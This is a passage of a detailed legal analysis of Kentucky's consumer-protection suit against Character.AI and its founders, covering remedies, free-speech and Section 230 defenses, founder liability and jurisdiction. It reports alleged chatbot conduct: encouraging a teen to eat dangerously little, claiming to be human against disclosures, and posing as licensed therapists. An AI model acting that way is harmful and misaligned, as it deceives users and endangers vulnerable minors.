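|---|---|---|
| Weak age checks | Until late 2025, the app relied on the birthdate a user entered. | Before allowing open-ended chat, check age by some method besides a stated birthdate, and hire outside testers to try to get past it. |
| Weak parental controls | Parents see how long a child spends with each character, but not the content of the chats. A child can cut off the reports. | Keep a parent's account linked until the parent ends the link, and alert the parent if the child mentions suicide. |
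| Ineffective filters | A chatbot encouraged a reporter posing as a 16-year-old to eat dangerously little. A warning appeared afterwards, and the chat went on. | Stop a minor's chat when it turns to self-harm, and test each new model for such replies before release. |
| Chatbots posing as therapists | The company strengthened a disclaimer but kept characters called "psychologist" or "doctor." | Remove these titles and block claims to hold a professional license. |
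| Chatbots claiming to be human | Chatbots contradict the notice that they are not real people. | Make chatbots answer truthfully when a user sincerely asks, and repeat the notice at fixed intervals. |

A judge could base some of the order's terms on existing state laws. California and New York already require companies that offer AI companions to tell users they are talking to a machine and to have safety procedures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). California also requires audits and protections for minors, and Nevada and Utah regulate the use of chatbots for mental health. If Character.AI already follows such rules elsewhere, it would have difficulty arguing that similar terms were unworkable in Kentucky.

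A filter requirement would be the hardest to write into an order. A language model can give different answers to the same message, so even a careful company would almost certainly violate a flat ban on harmful replies at some point. A duty to run certain tests and fix the failures would be easier to obey and to check. A rule against claiming to be human would need an exception for fiction, because a user writing a detective story presumably wants the detective to stay in character.

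Some of the terms also conflict with Coleman's privacy claims. Age checks and alerts to parents would require the company to collect and examine more information about children, and he accuses it of collecting too much already. An order could reduce the conflict by requiring the company to delete proof of age after checking it.

### The free-speech objection

Character Technologies raised a First Amendment defense in the Florida lawsuit by Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother. It argued that courts have long rejected claims that blame media companies for harmful speech, and that its users have a right to receive what the chatbots write. AEI, a Washington think tank, noted that the second argument rested partly on Garcia's request for a court order that would fundamentally change the chatbots. That argument is stronger in Kentucky, where the government itself is asking for such an order.

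Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case go ahead on May 21, 2025. She was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbots' output is speech at "this stage" of the case, before either side had presented its evidence. Courthouse News quotes her but summarizes her less cautiously, as saying that large language models are not speech. According to the Free Speech Center, she also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' output.

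The ruling drew strong criticism. Eric Goldman, a law professor, argued in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, that words strung together are obviously speech and that the real question is who is speaking. FIRE, which campaigns for free expression, called the judge's analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. EFF, a digital-rights group, warned that without any protection for chatbot output, a government could ban chatbots that criticized it.

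Goldman's criticism is convincing on the narrow point, but it does not settle whether Kentucky could get an order. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that the Constitution does not protect all speech and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

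Conway also allowed the product-liability claims only where they concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, and not the "ideas or expressions" within it. If a Kentucky judge drew the same line, the order's terms on age checks and parental controls would be the easiest to defend, and its terms on the content of replies the hardest. Goldman thinks this distinction is illusory because one cannot discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He also argued that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online. About a month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the US Supreme Court undercut that argument by upholding a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. A chatbot app with many lawful uses is a different case, but it is no longer tenable to argue that the First Amendment bars all mandatory age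 checks.

Garcia's claim under Florida's deceptive-practices law is closer to Coleman's first count. It rested on characters that insisted they were real people and on others labeled as psychologists or therapists, and Conway let it proceed. Goldman objected that such content is part of the entertainment, not advertising for it. Coleman can avoid this dispute for at least part of his case by focusing on what the company and its executives told the public. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so a ban on false safety promises could stand even if every chatbot reply were protected speech.

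The Garcia settlement made it unlikely that an appeals court would ever review Conway's ruling, and other courts were still considering the question in late 2026. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported that in October, a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University was arguing in federal court that the First Amendment did not protect OpenAI from her claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that in July, a court ordered Google to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI. A defamation claim treats a chatbot's output as a statement and still tries to hold the company liable for it. Kentucky could take the same position without having to argue that the output is not speech.

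### The Section 230 objection

Section 230 could block an order as well as a penalty. In paragraph 50, Coleman tries to answer that defense in advance by saying his claims concern the defendants' own conduct in designing the app and describing its safety. He also says the chatbots' replies are the defendants' own content, because they trained the model, set its filters and programmed it to imitate people.

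The second argument is open to challenge because users write many of the characters' descriptions and sample dialogue, and they steer every conversation. Reason quoted Goldman's suggestion that the law might come to treat a model and the person prompting it as "some kind of co-creators." If a user set up an abusive character and asked it to be cruel, the company could argue that the cruelty came from the user. That defense would be weaker if a character told a child, unprompted, that it was a real doctor.

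Each side's argument about Section 230 may conflict with its argument about free speech. Coleman's claim that the replies are the company's own content makes them look more like the company's own speech, which the First Amendment may protect. If the company claims the replies as its expression, it can hardly argue under Section 230 that they belong to someone else. Goldman noticed that the defendants in Garcia's case avoided the issue by relying on the users' right to receive the words, without saying who had written them.

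Character.AI did not invoke Section 230 in a case that Fortune (2025) discussed. A person the magazine interviewed took this as a sign that AI companies doubt the defense would work, but he acknowledged that no court had definitively settled the question. A company can also leave a defense out of one case for tactical reasons, and Character.AI could still try this one in Kentucky.

Recent rulings have mostly favored plaintiffs. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes two decisions by a federal court in California, *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), under which a platform may lose its Section 230 protection when its AI rewrites or enhances content such as advertisements. The same court held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) that a platform does not lose this protection by using AI merely to moderate content. A chatbot that composes entire replies is much closer to rewriting content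 than to moderating it. Judges have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least early in a case, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) argues that the highest court of Massachusetts, in the state's own suit against Meta, limited Section 230 so severely that it may hardly apply there anymore. None of these decisions binds a Kentucky judge. Even a judge who accepted the Section 230 defense for the chatbots' replies would have little reason to apply it to the company's own promises of safety, since no user wrote those.

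## Why the founders were sued personally

Coleman sued only two individuals, Shazeer and De Freitas. His office's announcement accused the company and its "owners" of breaking Kentucky law, according to WNKY's *AG Coleman sues AI chatbot company in relation to child safety*. "Owners" could include the investors who financed the app, but Coleman sued none of them. He also did not sue Google, which Sewell Setzer's mother had named in her Florida lawsuit. Horwitz quotes a Google spokesman as saying that Google had played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

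The executives who succeeded the founders are not defendants either. Dominic Perella became interim chief executive in August 2024, and Karandeep Anand took over in 2025. Anand's absence is surprising because he made three of the six public assurances that Coleman lists as misleading. Coleman does not explain his choice. One likely reason is that the founders designed the app and decided to release it. Another is that Shazeer, who reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars from the Google deal, might be able to pay a judgment that the company could not.

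A corporation's debts are normally its own, so founders are not liable for them just because they held shares or ran the company. Coleman has to connect each founder to the alleged violations. He can rely on the wording of the Consumer Protection Act, the founders' own actions, or an argument that the company was never truly separate from them.

### What Coleman alleges about each founder

The Kentucky Attorney General sets out the case against the founders mainly in paragraphs 19 to 27 and 39 to 44 of the complaint. Much of the wording is the same for both men, but the allegations against Shazeer go further.

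| Subject | Shazeer | De Freitas |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Chief executive and a technical lead | President and a technical lead |
| Technical work | Co-invented the app and personally coded much of its language model | The same |
| Management | Had direct control over product safety, the user interface and data collection | Supervised the model's release and directed the people who built and maintained it |
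| Money | Raised investment on the strength of his reputation at Google; was a majority shareholder | Took part in the funding; held shares |
| Earlier work at Google | LaMDA | LaMDA and Meena |
| Public assurance about the app | Said in January 2023 that it would help lonely or depressed people | None quoted |

The last row is a problem for the case against De Freitas, because the first count is about deception and Coleman quotes no public statement by De Freitas. In paragraph 43, Coleman even attributes the injuries for which he wants to hold De Freitas responsible to "Shazeer's personal decisions." This is probably a copying error, since the same sentence appears in the passage on Shazeer, and Coleman could correct it in an amended complaint. But as written, paragraph 43 does not explain how De Freitas's own decisions hurt anyone in Kentucky.

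Coleman also gives little evidence for his general claim that the founders directed the company's misconduct. The footnote to that claim, in paragraph 25, refers back to a 2023 interview with Shazeer. Elsewhere he mostly writes "Defendants" without saying which of the three did what.

### What the founders learned at Google

Coleman cites the founders' years at Google to argue that they knew chatbots could be dangerous before they launched one. He says Google held back both LaMDA and Meena because of safety concerns, and the founders then released similar technology without adequate safeguards. In paragraph 24, he argues that this history proves they had "actual knowledge" of the psychological dangers.

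The evidence for this is weaker than Coleman's wording suggests. He cites an NPR report from June 16, 2022, for Google's decision on LaMDA. The report came five days after the Washington Post published Blake Lemoine's claim that the model was sentient. The founders had already left Google by then, if Coleman's date for the founding of Character.AI is right. He cites no source for Google's reasons for withholding Meena.

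Coleman also says in paragraph 41 that Shazeer publicly acknowledged that Google considered the technology "too dangerous to release." Coleman puts the phrase in quotation marks but does not say where Shazeer used it. In the April 2023 interview that Coleman quotes at length, Shazeer said more casually that large companies worry about launching "products that can say anything," and guessed that Google had weighed the risks against the possible gains. He said that at a startup "you can kind of just move faster."

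These remarks show that Shazeer knew a chatbot's replies were unpredictable and that he wanted to release one quickly, but not that he expected it to harm children. A large company might hold back an unpredictable chatbot for fear of embarrassment or wrong answers. It also helps the founders that Google opened Bard, its own chatbot built on a version of LaMDA, to the public in March 2023. Coleman could answer that Google limited Bard to adults, while Character.AI accepted teenagers.

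Coleman has better evidence in a paper on LaMDA by Romal Thoppilan and colleagues, dated February 10, 2022, which lists both founders among its authors. The paper sets safety objectives for the model and discusses the risk that people will attribute a personality to such a system or talk to it without knowing it is artificial. It also describes work that remained to be done. Coleman argues in paragraph 10 that the founders launched Character.AI seven months later without finishing that work. Because the founders' names are on the paper, Coleman does not need to infer what they knew about the risk from Google's decisions.

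He also quotes Shazeer comparing the app to alchemy on a podcast in January 2023. Shazeer said the most fun part was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want." A judge could treat that as evidence of carelessness about users, though Shazeer may have been talking about creative uses of the technology.

### Whether the founders "used" an unlawful practice

The simplest way to hold the founders liable is through the Consumer Protection Act. KRS 367.190 lets the attorney general sue when "any person" has used an unlawful practice, and the act defines "person" to include human beings as well as corporations, so Coleman does not need to show that the company was a sham. If Shazeer used a deceptive practice, the act covers him even though he was working for the company at the time.

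It is harder to say when an executive "uses" a practice. Shazeer made the podcast remark himself, but the other assurances from his time in charge appeared on the company's website. Coleman would need evidence that Shazeer or De Freitas wrote, approved or knowingly left up those pages. The parts of the complaint that were public in January contain no email or meeting record showing that either man did so.

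The founders could point out that the legislature has made company officers liable more clearly elsewhere. In the same chapter of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (1984), a provision on prepaid burial contracts makes officers, owners, directors and shareholders personally liable if they knew that their company was breaking the rules on customers' trust money and failed to act promptly. The general ban on deceptive practices has no such provision.

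That comparison gives the founders only limited help. The burial provision makes people liable for failing to stop their company's violations. An executive who personally misleads the public has himself used a deceptive practice, so he can be held liable without a special provision. The comparison would help the founders more if Coleman could prove only that they held senior positions while others at the company made the promises.

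### Personal liability for taking part in a wrong

Kentucky's courts have long held company officers responsible for their own torts (civil wrongs such as negligence or fraud). In *Peters v. Frey* (1968), the Kentucky Court of Appeals, then the state's highest court, ruled that a corporation's agent is personally liable for a tort "although he was acting for the corporation." Frey was in charge of a company's trucks, and the plaintiff said he had negligently let one fall into disrepair.

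The leading case since then arose from a 1986 shooting in a Lexington bar, in which a customer shot Michael Smith in the back. Smith sued the gunman, the company that owned the bar, and Robert Shields, an officer and principal shareholder of the company. Smith alleged that Shields had been careless in managing the bar and supervising its employees. Two lower courts dismissed the claim against Shields on the ground that a shareholder is not liable for a company's debts.

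The Kentucky Supreme Court reversed that result in *Smith v. Isaacs* (1989), with Justice Leibson writing for six of the seven justices. He explained that the lower courts had confused two kinds of liability. Shields did not have to pay the company's debts, but his position did not excuse him from paying for harm caused by his own carelessness. An officer's carelessness can include failing to prevent wrongful conduct by employees under his control. The Kentucky Court of Appeals cited the same line of authority in *Young v. Vista Homes* (2007), a lawsuit over a defective house.

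Coleman's allegation that Shazeer personally controlled product safety resembles the claim against Shields. If Shazeer decided to launch without effective filters or warnings, that was his own act, whatever his title was. De Freitas's alleged supervision of the model's release supports a similar argument, though Coleman says less about his control over safety.

The comparison is limited because Smith wanted compensation for an injury caused by negligence, while Kentucky wants penalties for breaking a statute. A Kentucky judge would have to decide whether the same rule applies. A federal ruling on Kentucky law offers some support for applying it. In *KCH Services, Inc. v. Vanaire, Inc. et al* (2009), a trade secrets dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky refused to rule for an individual defendant before trial on claims based on both statutes and judge-made law.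 The judge saw open questions about the defendant's control over the company, his part in hiring the plaintiff's former employees, and whether he knew that the company was taking trade secrets.

Those questions would be useful in Kentucky's case too. The founders' control over the company is fairly easy to show. Their involvement in the design is also well supported, since Coleman says they wrote much of the code. Showing that they knew about harmful chats, or about false promises on the website, would need more proof.

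Raising money is a weaker basis for liability. In *Small v. Bailey*, a 1962 case about the wrongful taking of mining equipment, a lawyer named May had lent the mining company $100 for a payment connected with the equipment. Kentucky's highest court held that "mere lending of money" was not enough participation to make him liable. Shazeer did far more for Character Technologies than May did for the mining company, so the case would not clear him. But it suggests that Coleman gains little by stressing how much investment Shazeer attracted. Honest businesses attract investment too, and nobody in Kentucky decided to trust the app because Shazeer had raised money.

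Leibson's lenient approach to pleading helps Coleman at the start of the case. Leibson said a court should dismiss a claim only if no facts the plaintiff could prove would support it. Justice Wintersheimer dissented because he thought Smith had made only "bare allegations" about Shields's management. The founders could object to Coleman's broad wording on similar grounds, but they would be relying on the dissent in the 1989 case. The lack of detail would hurt Coleman more later, when he had to produce evidence.

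### The Federal Trade Commission's test

Coleman appears to have borrowed some of his wording from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency. In paragraphs 19 and 20 of the complaint, he says that each founder "formulated, directed, controlled, had the authority to control, or participated in" the practices it describes. The FTC has long used almost the same sentence when it sues executives along with their companies.

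The wording matches a test that federal courts apply to such executives. A well-known version comes from *FTC v. Amy Travel Service* (1989), in which a federal appeals court upheld a judgment against the people behind companies that sold misleading vacation packages by phone. To get an order against an individual, the FTC must prove that the company broke the law and that the individual took part directly in the unlawful practice or had the authority to control it.

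If the FTC wants money from the individual, it must also prove that he knew or should have known about the deception. It can do this by showing that he

- actually knew that the company was misrepresenting something important,
- was recklessly indifferent to whether the company's statements were true, or
- was aware of a high probability of fraud and deliberately avoided learning the truth.

The FTC does not have to prove that he intended to defraud anyone. How involved he was in the business can be evidence of what he knew.

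Coleman could probably meet the requirement for an injunction, because a chief executive and a president who founded the company would ordinarily have had the authority to change its public promises. Monetary relief would be harder to get, because he would have to show what each founder knew about the gap between those promises and the chats, and most of his evidence of what they knew predates the app.

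A Kentucky judge does not have to adopt the FTC's test, and Coleman does not cite a case that applies it to the state's law. Because he joins the alternatives with "or," his wording also covers a founder who could have controlled a practice but had no part in it, which is more than *Smith v. Isaacs* clearly supports. Under Leibson's reasoning, the founder would still have to do something wrong himself, even if only by supervising carelessly.

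Even if a court adopted the test, the state would still have to prove that a violation was willful before it could collect a penalty. In the career college case, the Court of Appeals accepted "inexcusable carelessness" as enough, a standard fairly close to the FTC's "should have known." But that case was about a company's carelessness. To collect a penalty from De Freitas, Coleman should have to prove that De Freitas himself was careless.

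### Why veil piercing is unlikely to work

Veil piercing makes a company's owners pay its debts because the company was not truly separate from them. Unlike the other approaches, it does not require proof that the owner took part in the particular wrong. Courts allow it only in extraordinary circumstances, and it can be "exceptionally difficult" to obtain, according to Stoll Keenon Ogden's *Kentucky Court of Appeals Squarely Holds Veil Piercing is Applicable to LLCs* (2026). The law firm quotes Stephen Bainbridge, a UCLA law professor, who called the remedy "rare, unprincipled, and arbitrary."

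The Kentucky Supreme Court set out the modern test for holding owners liable for a company's debts in *Inter-Tel Technologies v. Linn Station Properties* (2012). A landlord had won a judgment against a tenant company that had no assets left because its parent companies had been taking its revenue. The court made the parents pay. It required proof that the owners dominated the company so completely that it had lost its separate existence, and that treating it as separate would sanction fraud or promote injustice. A creditor's inability to collect is not enough injustice by itself. Courts look for signs such as too little capital, owners who drain the company's money, and a failure to keep proper records or hold required meetings.

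In paragraph 26 of the complaint, Coleman alleges that each defendant was the "agent, servant, partner, joint venturer, and/or alter ego" of the others. In paragraph 27, he adds "upon information and belief" that they formed a single enterprise. He does not describe mixed bank accounts, missing records or money that the founders took out of the company.

Some of his other allegations support the opposite conclusion. He says Shazeer raised venture capital to pay for a nationwide launch, which makes it hard to argue that the company was an unfunded shell. Investors also usually insist on a working board and proper accounts. The company failed to file its 2024 annual report in Kentucky, and the state revoked its authority to do business there on October 12, 2024. But one missed filing is weak evidence of domination, and the revocation came after both founders had left.

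Kentucky might have a better argument that the founders used the Google deal to enrich themselves while leaving the company without its best engineers and with a growing number of lawsuits. But Google's payments for the founders' shares or future work did not necessarily come out of the company's assets. Coleman's only detailed reference to the deal also weakens this argument, because he describes the company's announcement as promising "expanded funding to support product growth." He would need the deal's financial records to show that the founders drained the company. A court might also apply the law of Delaware, where the company is incorporated, and Delaware's courts are at least as reluctant to pierce the veil as Kentucky's.

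### What happened before and after the founders left

The founders' best defense against much of the case is that they had left the company by August 2024. Oberoi (2026) notes in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that the newly published chats in which chatbots encouraged starvation and self-injury date from 2025. Anand's three assurances and a user's email reporting that a chatbot had told them to throw themselves off a bridge are also from 2025. Coleman says in general terms that each founder directed or controlled the practices "at all times relevant to this Complaint," but he gives no details showing that either man still did so in 2025.

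Coleman could argue that the later chats came from a product the founders had designed badly, but he would need evidence of which model generated them. When the company announced the Google deal, it said it planned to make greater use of other developers' language models alongside its own. It also kept changing its safety filters. A transcript from 2025 is therefore not reliable evidence of how the founders' version of the app behaved in 2023. Oberoi tried the app in October 2026 and could not reproduce the behavior in the complaint, but one journalist's attempts are weak evidence of how often it happened.

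The two deaths that Coleman describes at length happened while Shazeer and De Freitas were still in charge. Juliana Peralta died on November 8, 2023, and Sewell Setzer in February 2024. WNKY wrongly dates Peralta's death to 2025, after the founders had left. According to Coleman, Peralta told a chatbot in about October 2023 that she was going to write a suicide letter. Both children used the app before the company introduced the suicide-prevention pop-up and the stronger disclaimers of late 2024.

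The deaths therefore help Coleman show that the app had serious faults while the founders ran it, but they do less to show what the founders knew. Coleman does not say that Shazeer or De Freitas saw either child's chats, or that anyone warned them about the children before the deaths. Both families sued after the founders had left. The three specific user or press complaints he dates all reached the company in 2025, and some app-store reviews he cites are from August 2024, the month the founders left. To prove that the founders ignored warnings about the app itself, he would need earlier complaints or internal reports.

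Leaving a company does not end an officer's liability for what they did there. *Personal and individual liability of officers of corporation* (2009), a section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, explicitly kept officers liable for one excise tax after they left their posts. The Consumer Protection Act has no equivalent rule, but one is hardly necessary for a person's own past conduct, because KRS 367.190 applies to anyone who "has used" an unlawful practice. Kentucky generally allows five years to sue for a statutory penalty, so a lawsuit filed in January 2026 would be in time for all conduct since the app's launch in September 2022.

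### Whether designing the app was deceptive

The founders can also argue that inventing a product does not deceive a consumer. The act applies to unlawful practices in "trade or commerce," which it defines in terms of advertising, offering, selling and distributing goods or services. Writing the code for a language model is none of these. The defense could say that even if De Freitas built a dangerous chatbot, he did not mislead anyone about it.

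Shazeer has a narrower version of this argument because he did speak in public. His remark that the app would be "super super helpful" to lonely or depressed people was a prediction, and courts often find that reasonable customers do not rely on vague optimism. He also said it on a technology podcast that few Kentucky parents were likely to hear. Coleman could reply that the remark was about people especially likely to be harmed by bad advice, and that Shazeer had no adequate basis for it.

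For the rest of the first count, Coleman has to rely on his claim that the defendants released the app without a clear warning that it could produce sexual, violent or psychologically harmful material. Releasing an app to the public is distribution, and the founders allegedly made that decision themselves. This is a better argument than treating the code as a false statement, though the 2019 ruling on the career college makes it hard to count a failure to warn as many violations.

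The second count avoids part of the problem because a practice can be unfair without being a lie. Coleman alleges that the defendants designed chatbots to imitate friendship so that children would reveal personal information. Shazeer's alleged control over data collection ties him directly to that claim. De Freitas's work on the model connects him to it too, but Coleman would still need to prove that De Freitas knew about or approved the use of children's chats. Both founders could answer that adults also wanted lifelike chatbots, and that making a character believable is different from setting out to exploit children.

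### What a court could order from a former executive

A civil penalty makes the most sense against the founders because it punishes past conduct. A judge should limit it to violations that each man committed or directed between September 2022 and August 2024. Three of the six public assurances on Coleman's list come from that period: Shazeer's podcast remark and two entries from the company's website. If each assurance counted as one violation, the maximum would be $6,000, and De Freitas would owe nothing for the podcast. Counting users instead could produce a far larger total, but it would have to exclude people who joined after the founders left.

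Disgorgement could also apply to someone who has left the company, if Kentucky could trace a profit to the unlawful conduct. Restitution of subscription fees fits the company better, because subscribers paid the company. Ordering the founders to return those fees would be easier to justify if they had received the money.

A permanent injunction would matter only if the founders returned to the companion chatbot business. FTC orders against individuals often require them to report new jobs and business roles for years, so the agency can see whether they have returned to the same kind of work. Coleman did not request a reporting requirement, and to justify one he would have to explain why the founders were likely enough to return.

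The third count is the hardest to apply to the founders, because the Consumer Data Protection Act took effect about 17 months after they left. Coleman accuses all three defendants of "ongoing collection" of children's data, but gives no facts showing that Shazeer or De Freitas were still involved.

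## January to October 2026: the case in court and Kentucky's power over the founders

Coleman's case went to Judge Phillip Shepherd of Franklin Circuit Court. There appears to be no published account of a removal to federal court, an answer, a motion to dismiss or a ruling between January and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) found neither an answer nor a ruling in the papers it reviewed.

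A slow start would be normal. Coleman's office sued TikTok under the same Consumer Protection Act in October 2024, and 16 months passed before a judge ruled on TikTok's motion to dismiss.

### Service and the choice of court

On January 8 the clerk issued seven summonses, three for the company and two for each founder. For each founder, one summons went back to Coleman's lawyers to deliver. The other went through Kentucky's Secretary of State, who forwards lawsuits to people outside the state, and its delivery was restricted to the addressee. The copies the Kentucky Attorney General published date from the day of filing, so their proof-of-service sections are blank.

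A defendant has 20 days from delivery to respond, and after that the state can ask for a default judgment. The founders would have to raise any objection to the court's power over them in their first motion or answer, because Kentucky's civil rules treat a late objection as waived. If they ignored the case, they could still attack a default judgment later, since a judgment from a court without power over the defendant is void.

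Coleman drafted the complaint to keep the case out of federal court. In paragraphs 47 to 49, he disclaims every federal claim and says he cites federal law only to show what standards the defendants should have met. In paragraph 50, he correctly adds that a federal defense such as Section 230 does not make a case federal. Out-of-state defendants can often move a case to federal court because the two sides are citizens of different states, but that ground is unavailable here because a state does not count as a citizen.

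### What happened to TikTok's motion to dismiss

TikTok made most of the arguments Character Technologies would likely make, and lost on all of them. In the Scott Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026), Judge Kathryn Gabhart held that Kentucky had jurisdiction over TikTok and that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment blocked the case at that stage. She also refused to apply the strict pleading rules for fraud to the state's consumer-protection claims.

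Shepherd does not have to follow Gabhart, another trial judge. Coleman's office told Gabhart that it was not suing over the content of any TikTok video, but his case against Character.AI relies heavily on what the chatbots wrote. Gabhart's reasoning therefore supports his claims about safety promises and app design better than his claims about particular chats. She also did not address individual executives, because Coleman sued only TikTok companies in that case.

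### Kentucky's long-arm statute

Shazeer and De Freitas live in California. A Kentucky court can order them to pay only if it has personal jurisdiction, meaning power over each of them as a defendant. Both a Kentucky statute and the US Constitution have to allow that jurisdiction.

The statute is KRS 454.210, a long-arm statute, which lets Kentucky courts hear claims against people outside the state based on certain activities. These include doing business in Kentucky or contracting to supply goods or services there. The statute also covers a person who causes injury in Kentucky by acting elsewhere, but only if that person regularly does business in the state or earns substantial revenue from it. Coleman cites the statute without saying which activity applies to the founders.

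The acts listed in Kentucky's long-arm statute fit the company's conduct much better than the founders'. Character Technologies sold the subscriptions and collected the revenue, while the founders worked in California and profited through their shares. This difference used to matter a great deal, because the Kentucky Supreme Court held in *Caesars Riverboat Casino v. Beach* (2011) that the list was narrower than the Constitution permits.

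The legislature largely removed that obstacle in 2024, when it extended the statute to cases where the Constitution would allow jurisdiction. The amended version probably applies to the founders, because Kentucky's presumption against retroactive laws is weaker for procedural changes and Coleman sued well after the amendment. The founders could still argue that the older version governs them, since almost everything they did at Character.AI came before the change. The main question is therefore likely to be whether the Constitution allows jurisdiction over them.

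### The constitutional test

The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process limits a state's power over outsiders. A court can hear any claim against a person in the state where that person lives. Elsewhere it can hear only claims connected to what the defendant did in relation to that state, and the plaintiff has to satisfy three requirements:

1. The defendant deliberately made contact with the state, for example by selling there.
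2. The claim arises from that contact or relates to it.
3. Making the defendant answer there is fair.

Coleman alleges in paragraph 29 that all three defendants have "continuous and systematic contacts" with Kentucky. Courts once used that phrase for companies that did enough business in a state to be sued there on any claim. Alleging such contacts no longer helps much, because the US Supreme Court now normally limits this broad jurisdiction to a company's home states, which for Character Technologies are Delaware and California.

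The company still has a weak argument that Kentucky courts lack jurisdiction over it. It registered to do business there on August 2, 2023, named an agent in Frankfort, sold subscriptions to residents and stored their chats. Gabhart relied on similar facts about TikTok, including its agreements with hundreds of thousands of Kentucky users. She contrasted them with *Hinners v. Robey* (2011), in which the Kentucky Supreme Court found no jurisdiction over a Missouri man who had sold one car to a Kentuckian on eBay. TikTok also let advertisers target particular Kentucky counties. Coleman describes no comparable local advertising by Character.AI, but a steady business with thousands of residents should be enough for jurisdiction.

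### Whether a nationwide launch is aimed at Kentucky

To show that Kentucky has power over the founders, Coleman has to rely mainly on the app's launch. He says in paragraph 39 that Shazeer "purposefully directed his conduct toward the United States marketplace," including Kentucky, by releasing an app that people could use in all fifty states. In paragraph 41 he calls this conduct "expressly aimed at a nationwide market that includes Kentucky." He makes the same argument about De Freitas more briefly.

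The words "expressly aimed" come from *Calder v. Jones* (1984). The *National Enquirer*, a tabloid based in Florida, published an article saying that the actress Shirley Jones drank too much to work. Jones lived in California and sued the publisher, the writer and the editor there. The writer and the editor objected that they worked in Florida and did not control where the tabloid was sold. The US Supreme Court ruled against them because the article was about a Californian's work in California, drew on sources there, and did its main damage there.

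Coleman alleges nothing comparable to the article about Jones. He does not allege that Shazeer or De Freitas designed anything for Kentuckians, advertised to them or visited the state. If releasing a product everywhere counts as aiming it at Kentucky, it also counts as aiming it at every other state, and the requirement means very little.

*Walden v. Fiore* (2014) makes Coleman's position harder. A police officer at Atlanta's airport had seized about $97,000 in cash from two professional gamblers on their way to Nevada, where they later sued him. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Nevada had no power over the officer, even if he knew that the gamblers would feel the loss there. He needed his own connection with Nevada, and a connection with people who had ties to the state was not enough. Coleman therefore cannot establish jurisdiction just by showing that the app hurt children in Kentucky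 and that the founders could have foreseen it.

He has a better precedent in *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021). The Supreme Court held that Montana and Minnesota could hear lawsuits against Ford over crashes there, even though Ford had originally sold the cars in other states. Ford had advertised, sold and repaired the same models in both states for years, and a company that serves a state's market like this can be sued there over related injuries. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that Ford's local sales caused the crashes.

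*Ford* would help Coleman show that his claims relate to the app's business in Kentucky, but not that the founders conducted that business themselves. The Court also expressly declined to consider internet transactions, so it did not decide whether offering an app everywhere is like running dealerships in a particular state.

Other courts disagree about how specific the targeting must be. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), four Supreme Court justices said that a British manufacturer's efforts to sell throughout the United States did not amount to targeting New Jersey. Two others agreed with the result on narrower grounds, so this reasoning did not have a majority. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court in California came closer to Coleman's view, holding that an online payment company could aim its conduct at California by knowingly taking data from a customer's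 device there, even though it did the same in every state. Coleman also alleges data collection, so the decision helps him, but it concerned a company rather than its founders and does not bind Kentucky's courts.

### The company's contacts and the founders' own

The founders' most obvious objection is that Character Technologies, not they, did business in Kentucky. *Calder* partly supports them, because the Supreme Court held there that a court must assess each defendant's contacts individually and cannot simply count an employer's contacts against an employee.

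But the Court also held that working for a company does not protect an employee from jurisdiction over his own acts. In *Balance Dynamics Corp. v. Schmitt Industries* (2000), the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky said that a company officer who was "actively and personally involved" in the disputed conduct could face jurisdiction even if he acted only on the company's behalf. Coleman can point to the founders' alleged coding, control over safety and decision to launch. He also bases their personal liability on these acts, but for jurisdiction he has to connect them to Kentucky as well as to the harm.

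In *Calder*, the Court rejected the writer and editor's comparison of themselves to a welder in Florida who works on a boiler that later explodes in California. It reasoned that the welder would have been guilty at most of "untargeted negligence," while the journalists had acted intentionally against someone in California. Shazeer and De Freitas fall somewhere between the two. Unlike the welder, they ran the company and profited from its national sales, but they did not single out anyone in Kentucky as the journalists had in California.

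Coleman can support his request for penalties with the 2019 ruling that "inexcusable carelessness" makes a violation willful. But describing the founders as merely careless would weaken his argument for jurisdiction, because it would make them look more like the welder. That argument would be stronger if he proved that they knowingly offered Kentucky families a product whose dangers they had concealed.

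Some of the founders' alleged acts give Coleman a stronger basis for suing them in Kentucky than others. Raising venture capital in California has no evident connection with the state. Shazeer's podcast remarks could reach Kentuckians, as any podcast could. The paid subscription introduced in May 2023 has a closer connection because it involved repeated sales to Kentucky residents and began while the founders were still in charge, but Coleman does not say which of them approved it.

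The company's registration in Kentucky could matter more than Coleman suggests. The company registered while Shazeer was chief executive and De Freitas was president. If either man signed the papers or decided to register the company, Coleman would have an act by a founder directed at Kentucky in particular. He mentions the registration only as a contact of the company, and does not say who arranged it. Even if a founder did, Coleman would have to show that his claims relate to the registration, which was a formality and did not mislead any parent.

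If a court accepted Coleman's allegation that the company is the founders' alter ego, with no separate existence, it could also treat the company's contacts with Kentucky as theirs. The lack of evidence weakens this argument, as it does his case for veil piercing.

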